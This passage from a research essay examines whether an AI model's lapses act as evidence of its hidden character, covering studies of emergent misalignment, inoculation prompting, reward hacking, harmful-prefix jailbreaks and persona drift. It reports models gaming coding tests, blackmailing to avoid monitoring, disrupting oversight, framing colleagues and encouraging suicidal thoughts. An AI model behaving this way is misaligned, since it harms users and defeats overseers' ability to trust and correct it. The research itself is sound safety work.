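He also ran an experiment in which he used a stronger model to adjust the original model's token probabilities between one unsupported claim and the next claim. Tokens became less likely if the two models disagreed about them by an unusual amount. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second unsupported claims, depending on the model, so the words between the two claims affect whether the second is unsupported. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first error, however, because the stronger model might also have prevented errors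 after a true claim.

Errors also became more frequent over the course of an answer. On one benchmark, the estimated error rate for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from about 11% at the start to 28% at the end. If a model were a Bayesian mixture with fixed lapse rates, the error rate in text it wrote itself would not rise on average. The rise could mean that the model's earlier errors lead to later ones, or just that it states the best-known facts first.

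Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model had to add a given word's number to a running total. To control the earlier errors directly, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They marked an answer as correct if the model had updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an old error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

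The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, they were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, so context length explains part of the decline. Larger models were no less affected by earlier errors, but models that write out their reasoning before answering were not affected.

This experiment provides the best evidence that a model's apparent errors cause more errors, because only the history changed. It doesn't show how much a single error matters, because a history with a 25% error rate, for example, would contain about 25 errors by turn 100. Sinha and colleagues also varied the share of errors rather than their position, so the results don't show whether correct answers offset an earlier error.

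The effect may depend on the difficulty of the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that the running total requires a lookup and a two-digit addition each turn. In its own tests, models kept an accurate count over many turns when they only had to add one and write down the result. If arithmetic errors spread mainly when the next step is hard, they may be weak evidence about a lapse such as an insult, which takes no special effort to avoid.

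### Bad examples and changes of role

A lapse in character might affect more of a model's later behaviour than a mistake in arithmetic would. But the S-curves that Bigelow and colleagues measured for traits such as narcissism show that behaviour can also change suddenly after many examples have accumulated, so a sudden change doesn't imply that a single act caused it. The last example before the change may have been no stronger as evidence than the others.

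That experiment used examples and test questions about the same trait, so it doesn't show whether narrow bad behaviour in the context causes broad misbehaviour. Fine-tuning can have this effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model gave aligned answers over 95% of the time before it was trained on wrong advice, and misaligned answers over 40% of the time afterwards. But Nardo's argument is about bad behaviour in the context, not in training.

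Lu and colleagues tested whether leaving the assistant character makes a model more likely to do harm on an unrelated subject. They combined their 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. They measured how far the model's internal activity in the first reply was from the default assistant's. The greater the distance, the more harmful the next replies tended to be, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. When the first reply was close to the default assistant, the next one was very rarely harmful.

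With correlations of this size, distance from the assistant explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The particular role also matters, since the demon complied with more harmful requests than the angel even though both roles are about equally far from the assistant. This is a problem for a simple account with one good character and one bad one, because most ways of leaving the assistant character don't lead to its opposite.

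The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own reply, because the instruction to play the role could have influenced the second answer directly. To separate the two effects, researchers could keep the first reply but remove the instruction, or keep the instruction and replace the first reply with one from the default assistant.

### Recovery after a harmful opening

Researchers also test models by starting a reply with harmful text that the model didn't write and checking whether the model continues it. Qi and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training often changes the model's predictions mainly for the first few tokens of a reply. Once those tokens are harmful, the training has little effect on the rest.

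In this case, a few words can change a whole reply. Under Nardo's argument, a hidden character would explain this, but training that affects only the start of a reply would have the same result without one.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about the next reply. If the harmful opening has shifted the weight to another character, the model should still be more likely to misbehave when the user asks about something else. If the training was only shallow, working on the first few tokens of a reply, it should work again when the next reply starts, so the lapse should be less likely to last. An experiment that stops at the end of the harmful reply can't distinguish between them.

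*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides some indirect evidence. It examined the network's internal state every 25 tokens in replies of up to 500 tokens, each time inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Harmful and harmless replies were much easier to tell apart from the state at the marker than from the state at the reply's own last token, and the difference became clearer as the replies got longer.

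A network can therefore recognise a harmful reply even after a long stretch of harmful text, and a reminder of the assistant's turn makes that recognition easier to detect. This supports the shallow-training explanation, because it suggests that the lapse hasn't erased what safety training taught. But a villain can also recognise harm, so recognition alone doesn't show that the compliant character is still present.

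Developers can train models to recover from a deviant act. One method Qi and colleagues propose is to add training examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes this method and another, in which a model learns to produce a special reset token that discards the reply so far, and then starts again.

A reset removes the lapse from the context, so the model can't use it as evidence of which Bob is writing. Training on recoveries leaves the lapse in place but teaches the model that a good continuation can follow it, which amounts to adding a character that reforms quickly. For example, if harmful text had a 20% chance of turning into a refusal at each sentence, about 89% of replies would turn within ten sentences. A lapse could then still be strong evidence of who was writing but predict little about how the reply would end.

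*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a method that trains the model in stages. It measures how strongly each method suppressed successive tokens in 200 unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, suppression averaged 3.3 for ordinary DPO and 9.0 for the staged method across three models. The staged method also made the models more robust to harmful text inserted at the start of a reply.

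So training can change how long a lapse lasts. However, the suppression score shows only that the next unsafe token has become less likely, not how often a model returns to safe behaviour or whether it stays there in later replies. The unsafe replies also came from the same kind of data as the training examples, so the effect might be smaller on less familiar text.

### Drift in long conversations

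Lu and colleagues also followed their three models over conversations of up to 15 turns. Another model played the user and discussed coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations on each subject for each pairing of models. The models stayed close to the assistant character in conversations about coding and writing but drifted away from it in emotional and philosophical ones. This pattern held for all three models that played the user.

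In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, even though the user wasn't deliberately trying to make it break its rules. The average movement over 100 conversations was gradual, but this doesn't show that the model changed gradually within each conversation. The average would also change smoothly if the model flipped suddenly once in each conversation, at different turns.

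Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. If they're right, a lapse should do little lasting harm once the user changes the subject.

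The analysis doesn't fully support this conclusion, because Lu and colleagues didn't include the model's previous position as a separate predictor. A message about debugging usually comes from a conversation that has been about coding all along, so it could predict the model's position even if the model was slow to change. A better test would switch a conversation from an emotional subject to coding halfway through, then compare the model's position with its position in a conversation that was about coding from the start. Roose's request for a rake was an informal version of this test, and its mixed result shows why one conversation isn't enough.

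A developer can also push a model back towards the assistant without changing the conversation that would normally draw it away. Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the part of the network's activity that measures its similarity to the assistant. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned the model a bad persona, without lowering its performance on capability tests. But the intervention acts on every token, and the result doesn't measure how well an unmodified model recovers.

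Other evidence suggests that models don't readily recover by themselves. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues as finding that models don't recover after a wrong turn in a conversation. But a model that has misunderstood a task may lack the information it needs to correct itself, whereas a rude model only has to become polite again.

### How to measure the exchange rate

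None of these experiments measures how many compliant acts cancel one deviant act, or counts how often the same model departs from compliant behaviour and how often it returns. A harmful opening can change the rest of a reply, but changing a trait such as narcissism took repeated examples. Sinha and colleagues' models did better after a correct history than after one with errors, which suggests that earlier compliance helps. Testing the Bayesian arithmetic would require placing the same lapse after different amounts of good behaviour, which none of these studies did.

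A researcher could choose a lapse that is easy to recognise, such as an unprovoked insult, and write contexts that vary the number and order of compliant and deviant sentences. Each context would be followed by a neutral question on a new subject. If the earlier insult had only made the model more likely to defend what it had already said, that would not lead it to insult the user again in its answer.

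The table gives the predicted chance that the next sentence is deviant. One column uses the two Bobs, with their usual rates and a 1% prior weight on the pretender. The other uses the single Bob whose lapse rate could be anything.

| Earlier sentences | Two Bobs | One Bob with an unknown lapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 50 compliant | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| 1 deviant | 5.1% | 1.1% |
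| 50 compliant, then 1 deviant | 0.15% | 0.73% |
| 1 deviant, then 50 compliant | 0.15% | 0.73% |
| 50 compliant, then 3 deviant | 9.8% | 2.0% |

Fifty compliant sentences cut the chance of another lapse by a factor of about 33 with two Bobs, but by only a third with one. The experiment could therefore show whether the model behaves as if there were two distinct characters, as well as how strongly it reacts to a lapse. If results differed between the two rows with 50 compliant sentences and one deviant sentence, the order of the sentences would matter, and neither column would describe the model.

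To find the exchange rate, the researcher would add compliant sentences after a lapse until the chance of another lapse returned to what it was before the first. For the two Bobs, this should take about 44 sentences. Estimating a lapse rate of 0.2% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 50,000 sampled sentences for each context. A milder lapse that happens more often would need fewer samples, but it would be weaker evidence for a hidden character.

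The experiment should also compare lapses the model wrote with lapses a researcher inserted. The model makes the same predictions from identical contexts, whoever wrote them, but the two kinds of lapse tend to occur in different contexts. A model usually writes a lapse when the context has already made one fairly likely, while a researcher can insert one anywhere, perhaps in a style the model would never use. Moving the model's own lapses into other conversations would separate the effect of the lapse from that of the conversation that produced it.

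To measure returns, the researcher would let the model continue many times from the same lapse, with neutral user messages written in advance. The researcher would have to count lapses over a longer stretch than one sentence, because even the pretender writes a polite sentence 90% of the time.

If the two Bobs describe the model and the lapse came in the first sentence, about half of the continuations should average 0.2 further lapses in 200 sentences, and the other half 20. With one Bob, the continuations would average about two lapses overall and wouldn't form two separate groups. Continuations from an equally long compliant context would give a baseline rate of lapses. Repeating the test with the model's written reasoning on and off would show whether the protection that Sinha and colleagues found in arithmetic extends to character.

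## When does a deviant act count as evidence about character?

An unprovoked insult is good evidence about a model's character because little else explains it. Most deviant acts have other possible causes. A user may have asked for the act, an instruction may have been ambiguous, or the assistant may have made an honest mistake. Each of these possibilities raises c, the probability that the compliant character would produce the act, and so lowers the likelihood ratio h/c.

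### Acts that someone requested

Suppose Alice asks Bob to write a rave review of croissants in the voice of a food critic. Bob would agree 90% of the time if he is sincere and 95% of the time if he secretly loves croissants. Writing the review therefore multiplies the odds that he is a secret croissant-lover by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, instead of by 100. If the probability was 1% before the review, it is still about 1% afterward.

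A refusal now provides more evidence than a review does. The sincere Bob refuses 10% of the time and the pretender 5%, so a refusal halves the odds that Bob is the pretender and cancels the evidence from about 13 reviews.

Statisticians call this *explaining away*. When an event has two possible causes, evidence for one makes the other less likely. Suppose a reader finds Bob's praise for croissants on a torn page and can't see what came before it. Suppose also that one in 100 of Bob's sentences answers a request like Alice's, whether or not he secretly loves croissants. The praise then raises the probability that he does from 1% to about 10%. If the rest of the page turns up and contains the request, the probability falls back to about 1%. If it shows that nobody asked, the probability rises to about 50%.

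An act can be evidence about character even when a user requested it. If Alice asks for help with a burglary, a well-behaved assistant should refuse, so c stays low. Helping may also be evidence of obedience, which is enough to make the assistant cause harm. Some jailbreaks fill the prompt with examples of an assistant granting harmful requests, and Marks and colleagues attribute their success to overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests. Those examples needn't suggest secret malice, because the requests explain the acts.

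### Honest mistakes

The two-character calculation also leaves out people who mean well but often slip. Suppose a third, careless Bob hates croissants but praises them by mistake in one sentence out of 20. The table gives the probability of each Bob after one, two and three lapses in a row.

| Character | Lapse rate | Prior weight | After one lapse | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
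| Steady Bob | 0.1% | 90% | 14% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| Careless Bob | 5% | 9% | 70% | 69% | 53% |
| Secret croissant-lover | 10% | 1% | 16% | 31% | 47% |

Without the careless Bob, the secret croissant-lover would have a probability of about 50% after one lapse and 99% after two. His prior weight and reveal rate are the same in both versions. But when the careless Bob is included, the two well-meaning Bobs together lapse in about 0.5% of sentences, so the first lapse multiplies the odds on the secret croissant-lover by about 18 instead of 100. Using only two characters means assuming that there are almost no innocent explanations for a lapse.

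Both versions give a probability of about 5.1% that Bob's next sentence is also a lapse, but for different reasons. The difference matters if a pretender would also deceive people about more important things than breakfast.

How much the careless Bob lowers the pretender's probability depends on the act. Well-meaning people often get a date wrong, but they rarely threaten blackmail by mistake. If the careless Bob commits an act as rarely as the steady one does, the pretender's probability goes back up to about 50%.

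### The same code with and without a request

The closest experiments on explaining away change a model's training rather than its context. Researchers train a model on bad behaviour, with or without an explanation for it in the prompt, then remove the explanation and test how the model behaves in other situations.

The 2025 experiments by Betley and colleagues that introduced emergent misalignment compared a model's answers to unrelated questions with its answers to questions that resembled its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends these experiments. The original team fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding conversations in which the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked for it or giving a warning. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous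 medical advice. The rate rose to 65% when the researchers changed the questions to resemble a coding task.

As controls, Betley and colleagues trained other models on secure code, or on the same insecure code with user messages requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment. They suggested that a request can explain the code without malicious intent. Marks and colleagues similarly reason that a character who slips vulnerabilities into code is probably malicious, subversive or sarcastic, but one who supplies them on request is just following instructions.

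Because training repeats an act many times, even a likelihood ratio slightly above one should have had a large combined effect. If each requested lapse multiplied the odds by 1.06, 79 of them would raise the probability that the model is a pretender from 1% to about 50%. So either the ratio for requested code was extremely close to one, or training doesn't accumulate evidence according to Bayes' rule.

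Dubiński and colleagues then found a limit to the protection. They trained GPT-4.1 seven times on insecure code that users had requested, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the questions included added text about preparing materials for a class, an average of 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same text. GPT-4o showed no clear effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

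Explaining away doesn't predict the 7.1%. If the model had learned only that the assistant writes insecure code for teachers who ask for it, a mention of a class would give it no reason to make sexist remarks when asked about gender roles.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* turns this kind of explanation into a training method. A developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

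*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) first tested its method on GPT-4.1, using training answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers without any added instruction learned both habits. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, but often still in capitals.

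Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, on reward hacking and on unpopular tastes, such as a preference for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three datasets caused some broad misalignment, which was greatly reduced by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples. The models still learned to write insecure code. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by "explaining away" the malicious intent that a model would otherwise infer from the examples.

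Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested a more specific prediction. If a prompt makes an ordinary model likely to misbehave, misbehaviour after that prompt should be weak evidence about character. Prompts that bring out more bad behaviour before training should therefore give more protection during it. The correlation between these two effects was 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.57 for cheating on coding tests, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

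Two results, however, do not fit a simple account in which protection depends only on how well the prompt explains the act. None of the prompts made the base version of Qwen 2 cheat on coding tests before training, yet some of them still reduced the cheating it learned. Small changes in wording also mattered. Replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if the above solution is correct" made a prompt for reducing sycophancy much less effective.

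A member of the project proposed a different account in a comment on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*. On this view, training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona" because the prompt asks for worse behavior than the training examples show. This account can also be stated in terms of likelihood ratios. If someone tells Bob to be as nasty as he can and he only grumbles, the grumbling is evidence that he is nice.

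A later replication supports the main result. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reduced the rates of emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%. Sycophancy has been harder to fix. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected a user's false claim, and suppressing agreement is of little use if the model doesn't then give the right answer.

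### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. For example, a program can exit before the tests run so that the grader records a pass.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to exploit loopholes in the company's own coding environments. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, the models learned about the loopholes from their prompts or from synthetic documents, then went through reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned a reward. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in evaluations unrelated to coding.

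Dubiński and colleagues report that when the training prompt framed hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked, but their wider misalignment was 75% to 90% lower. They also say Anthropic has started using this framing to train its Claude models.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both effects with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass by cheating. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, including whether the model blackmails someone to avoid being monitored. Five models that learned to cheat without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with a prompt that called hacking "aligned behavior in this case" scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

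Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had less success with four open-weight models. The models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only in some evaluations. In the four most misaligned runs with hints in the prompt, average misalignment rates were 4.0% to 6.4%, although up to 27% of replies in one evaluation framed a colleague for misconduct. Inoculation had no measurable benefit, and the prompt that asked the model to hack had the highest average misalignment. In a discussion of their post, a reader and the person who replied agreed that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

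### Character or a link to the prompt

Inoculation could also work without any inference about character. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, report that adding the same arbitrary prompt to every training example can keep a behaviour from spreading. The model learns to show the behaviour only when the prompt is present, even if the prompt doesn't explain the behaviour. They couldn't determine how much of inoculation's effect comes from this, but they think it depends heavily on the setup.

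Tan and colleagues' experiments show that the meaning of the prompt can matter too. A prompt about subtle errors in the code protected against emergent misalignment from insecure code, but a meaningless string did not, and neither did a prompt that only mentioned writing code for users. Wichers and colleagues also found that relevant instructions worked much better than unrelated ones. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, some protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If the prompt had only become a trigger for misalignment, using it again should have brought the misalignment back in full.

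In other experiments, the prompt did become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those answers. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine rarely or never gave that name without the instruction, but almost always gave it with the instruction. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona in many cases. An instruction not to play a character can't explain why the assistant is playing one, so these models were responding more to the words than to their meaning.

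Two changes to training weakened such triggers. In one experiment, the models learned to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. After GPT-4.1 trained on false answers it had written itself, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned when the prompt was present during testing, compared with 21.6% after it trained on another model's false answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training answers reduced this rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning supplies an innocent explanation for the false answers, such as that the user wants them. But including only empty reasoning tags reduced the rate to 6.3%, so much of the improvement may have come from the format.

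Bayes' rule could explain why training on a model's own answers does less harm. A text that the model would already have written after a given prompt is no evidence that a different character is writing. However, training also changes any network less when the text is less surprising, whether or not the network represents characters. Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which inoculation makes the examples less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

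Researchers could train a model on acts that are surprising but equally likely from good and bad characters, like the Latin quotations of the two Bobs, to tell the two explanations apart. The unpopular tastes come close to this. They caused some emergent misalignment even though liking bad recorder music isn't immoral, which suggests that surprise could be enough. But a model may have learned from fiction or online jokes that people with perverse tastes tend to be perverse in other ways.

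Evidence from inside the network supports a role for characters. OpenAI's *emergent misalignment* reports that some misaligned reasoning models had more active "misaligned persona" features and mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. This shows that training on bad behaviour can change which character a model plays. It does not show that requesting the bad behaviour prevents this change by explaining the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were more likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour if they put the network in a state similar to its state during inoculated training. This similarity predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity of wording or meaning did. The study covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models, and its results are correlational.

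Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, offer a way to reduce the behaviour that returns under unrelated prompts. They repeated good examples, which were 5% of the data, until they made up a quarter of the training. They paired these examples with varied ordinary prompts and inoculated the rest. This worked better than inoculating everything across six combinations of model and behaviour, and it also reduced emergent misalignment in all three tests with harmful advice. The good examples show the model how the assistant behaves when nobody asks it to misbehave, which the inoculated examples can't do.

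When Dymkiewicz and colleagues put bad replies under the ordinary prompts, the unwanted behaviour increased substantially. Putting good replies under the inoculation prompt had little effect on behaviour elsewhere. We should expect this if an unrequested lapse is stronger evidence about character than good behaviour is. However, training on unrequested lapses also directly teaches the model to misbehave under ordinary prompts, and the unwanted behaviour was already too rare for more good replies to reduce it much.

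### What would lower the ratio in deployment

These training results may not apply to a lapse within a conversation, where the model's weights don't change and both the lapse and its explanation stay in the context. Researchers could test this directly by putting the same insult in two contexts, one where the user asked for it as part of a joke and one where nobody did, and then comparing the model's answers to an unrelated question.

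If context works in the same way, an error should count less against the assistant's character when its cause is known. Suppose an assistant gives a customer the wrong delivery date because a database returned the wrong record. If the record is visible in the context, a sincere assistant and a pretender would probably both have given that date, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. If the application deletes the record to save space but keeps the answer, the context contains the false statement without its cause.

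The assistant's own excuse is weaker evidence than the database record, because a pretender can make excuses too. Self-correction is evidence of sincerity only if sincere characters do it more often than pretenders. In the example with three Bobs, suppose the steady and careless Bobs correct 80% of their lapses and the secret croissant-lover corrects 20% of his. A correction then lowers the probability that Bob is the secret croissant-lover from 16% to about 4%, while no correction raises it to about 43%.

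A developer could also give the well-meaning but fallible character a higher prior probability. If the careless Bob's prior were 30% instead of 9%, with the difference taken from the steady Bob, the probability of the secret croissant-lover after one lapse would be only 6%. But lapses would become more than twice as common, because the careless Bob makes more of them. It would be better to teach the model that a good assistant sometimes errs and then corrects the mistake, without teaching it to err more often. Training on examples in which the assistant recovers from a harmful opening may do some of this.

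Similarly, the forum post *maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good but* suggests that the data for a model's first stage of training include text about AIs that are good but hack rewards, so that learning to cheat doesn't imply being evil.

Jose and Stastny tested a related idea, and it failed. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even in debates and under hostile prompts. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores in four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any of the five runs without the documents. Some of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model more willing to disrupt monitoring.

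In another test, Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents linking reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, a link it didn't already make. Learning to cheat then made the model reason more like a consequentialist. They suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override the existing one between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and training on a larger scale or with better documents might override the existing association. But their result means that when a model says good assistants make mistakes, a developer can't rely on that to predict how it will respond to its own mistakes.

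Other character training may help even if it has nothing to do with mistakes. *Context Awareness* took 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, each trained to have a different persona, and fine-tuned them on harmful data. Afterwards, all 11 gave fewer severely misaligned answers than the model without a persona, including those whose personas had no obvious connection to safety. The post attributes this to persona training teaching a model to recognise what kind of situation it is in. A model that does this well might also be better at telling a requested insult from an unprovoked one.
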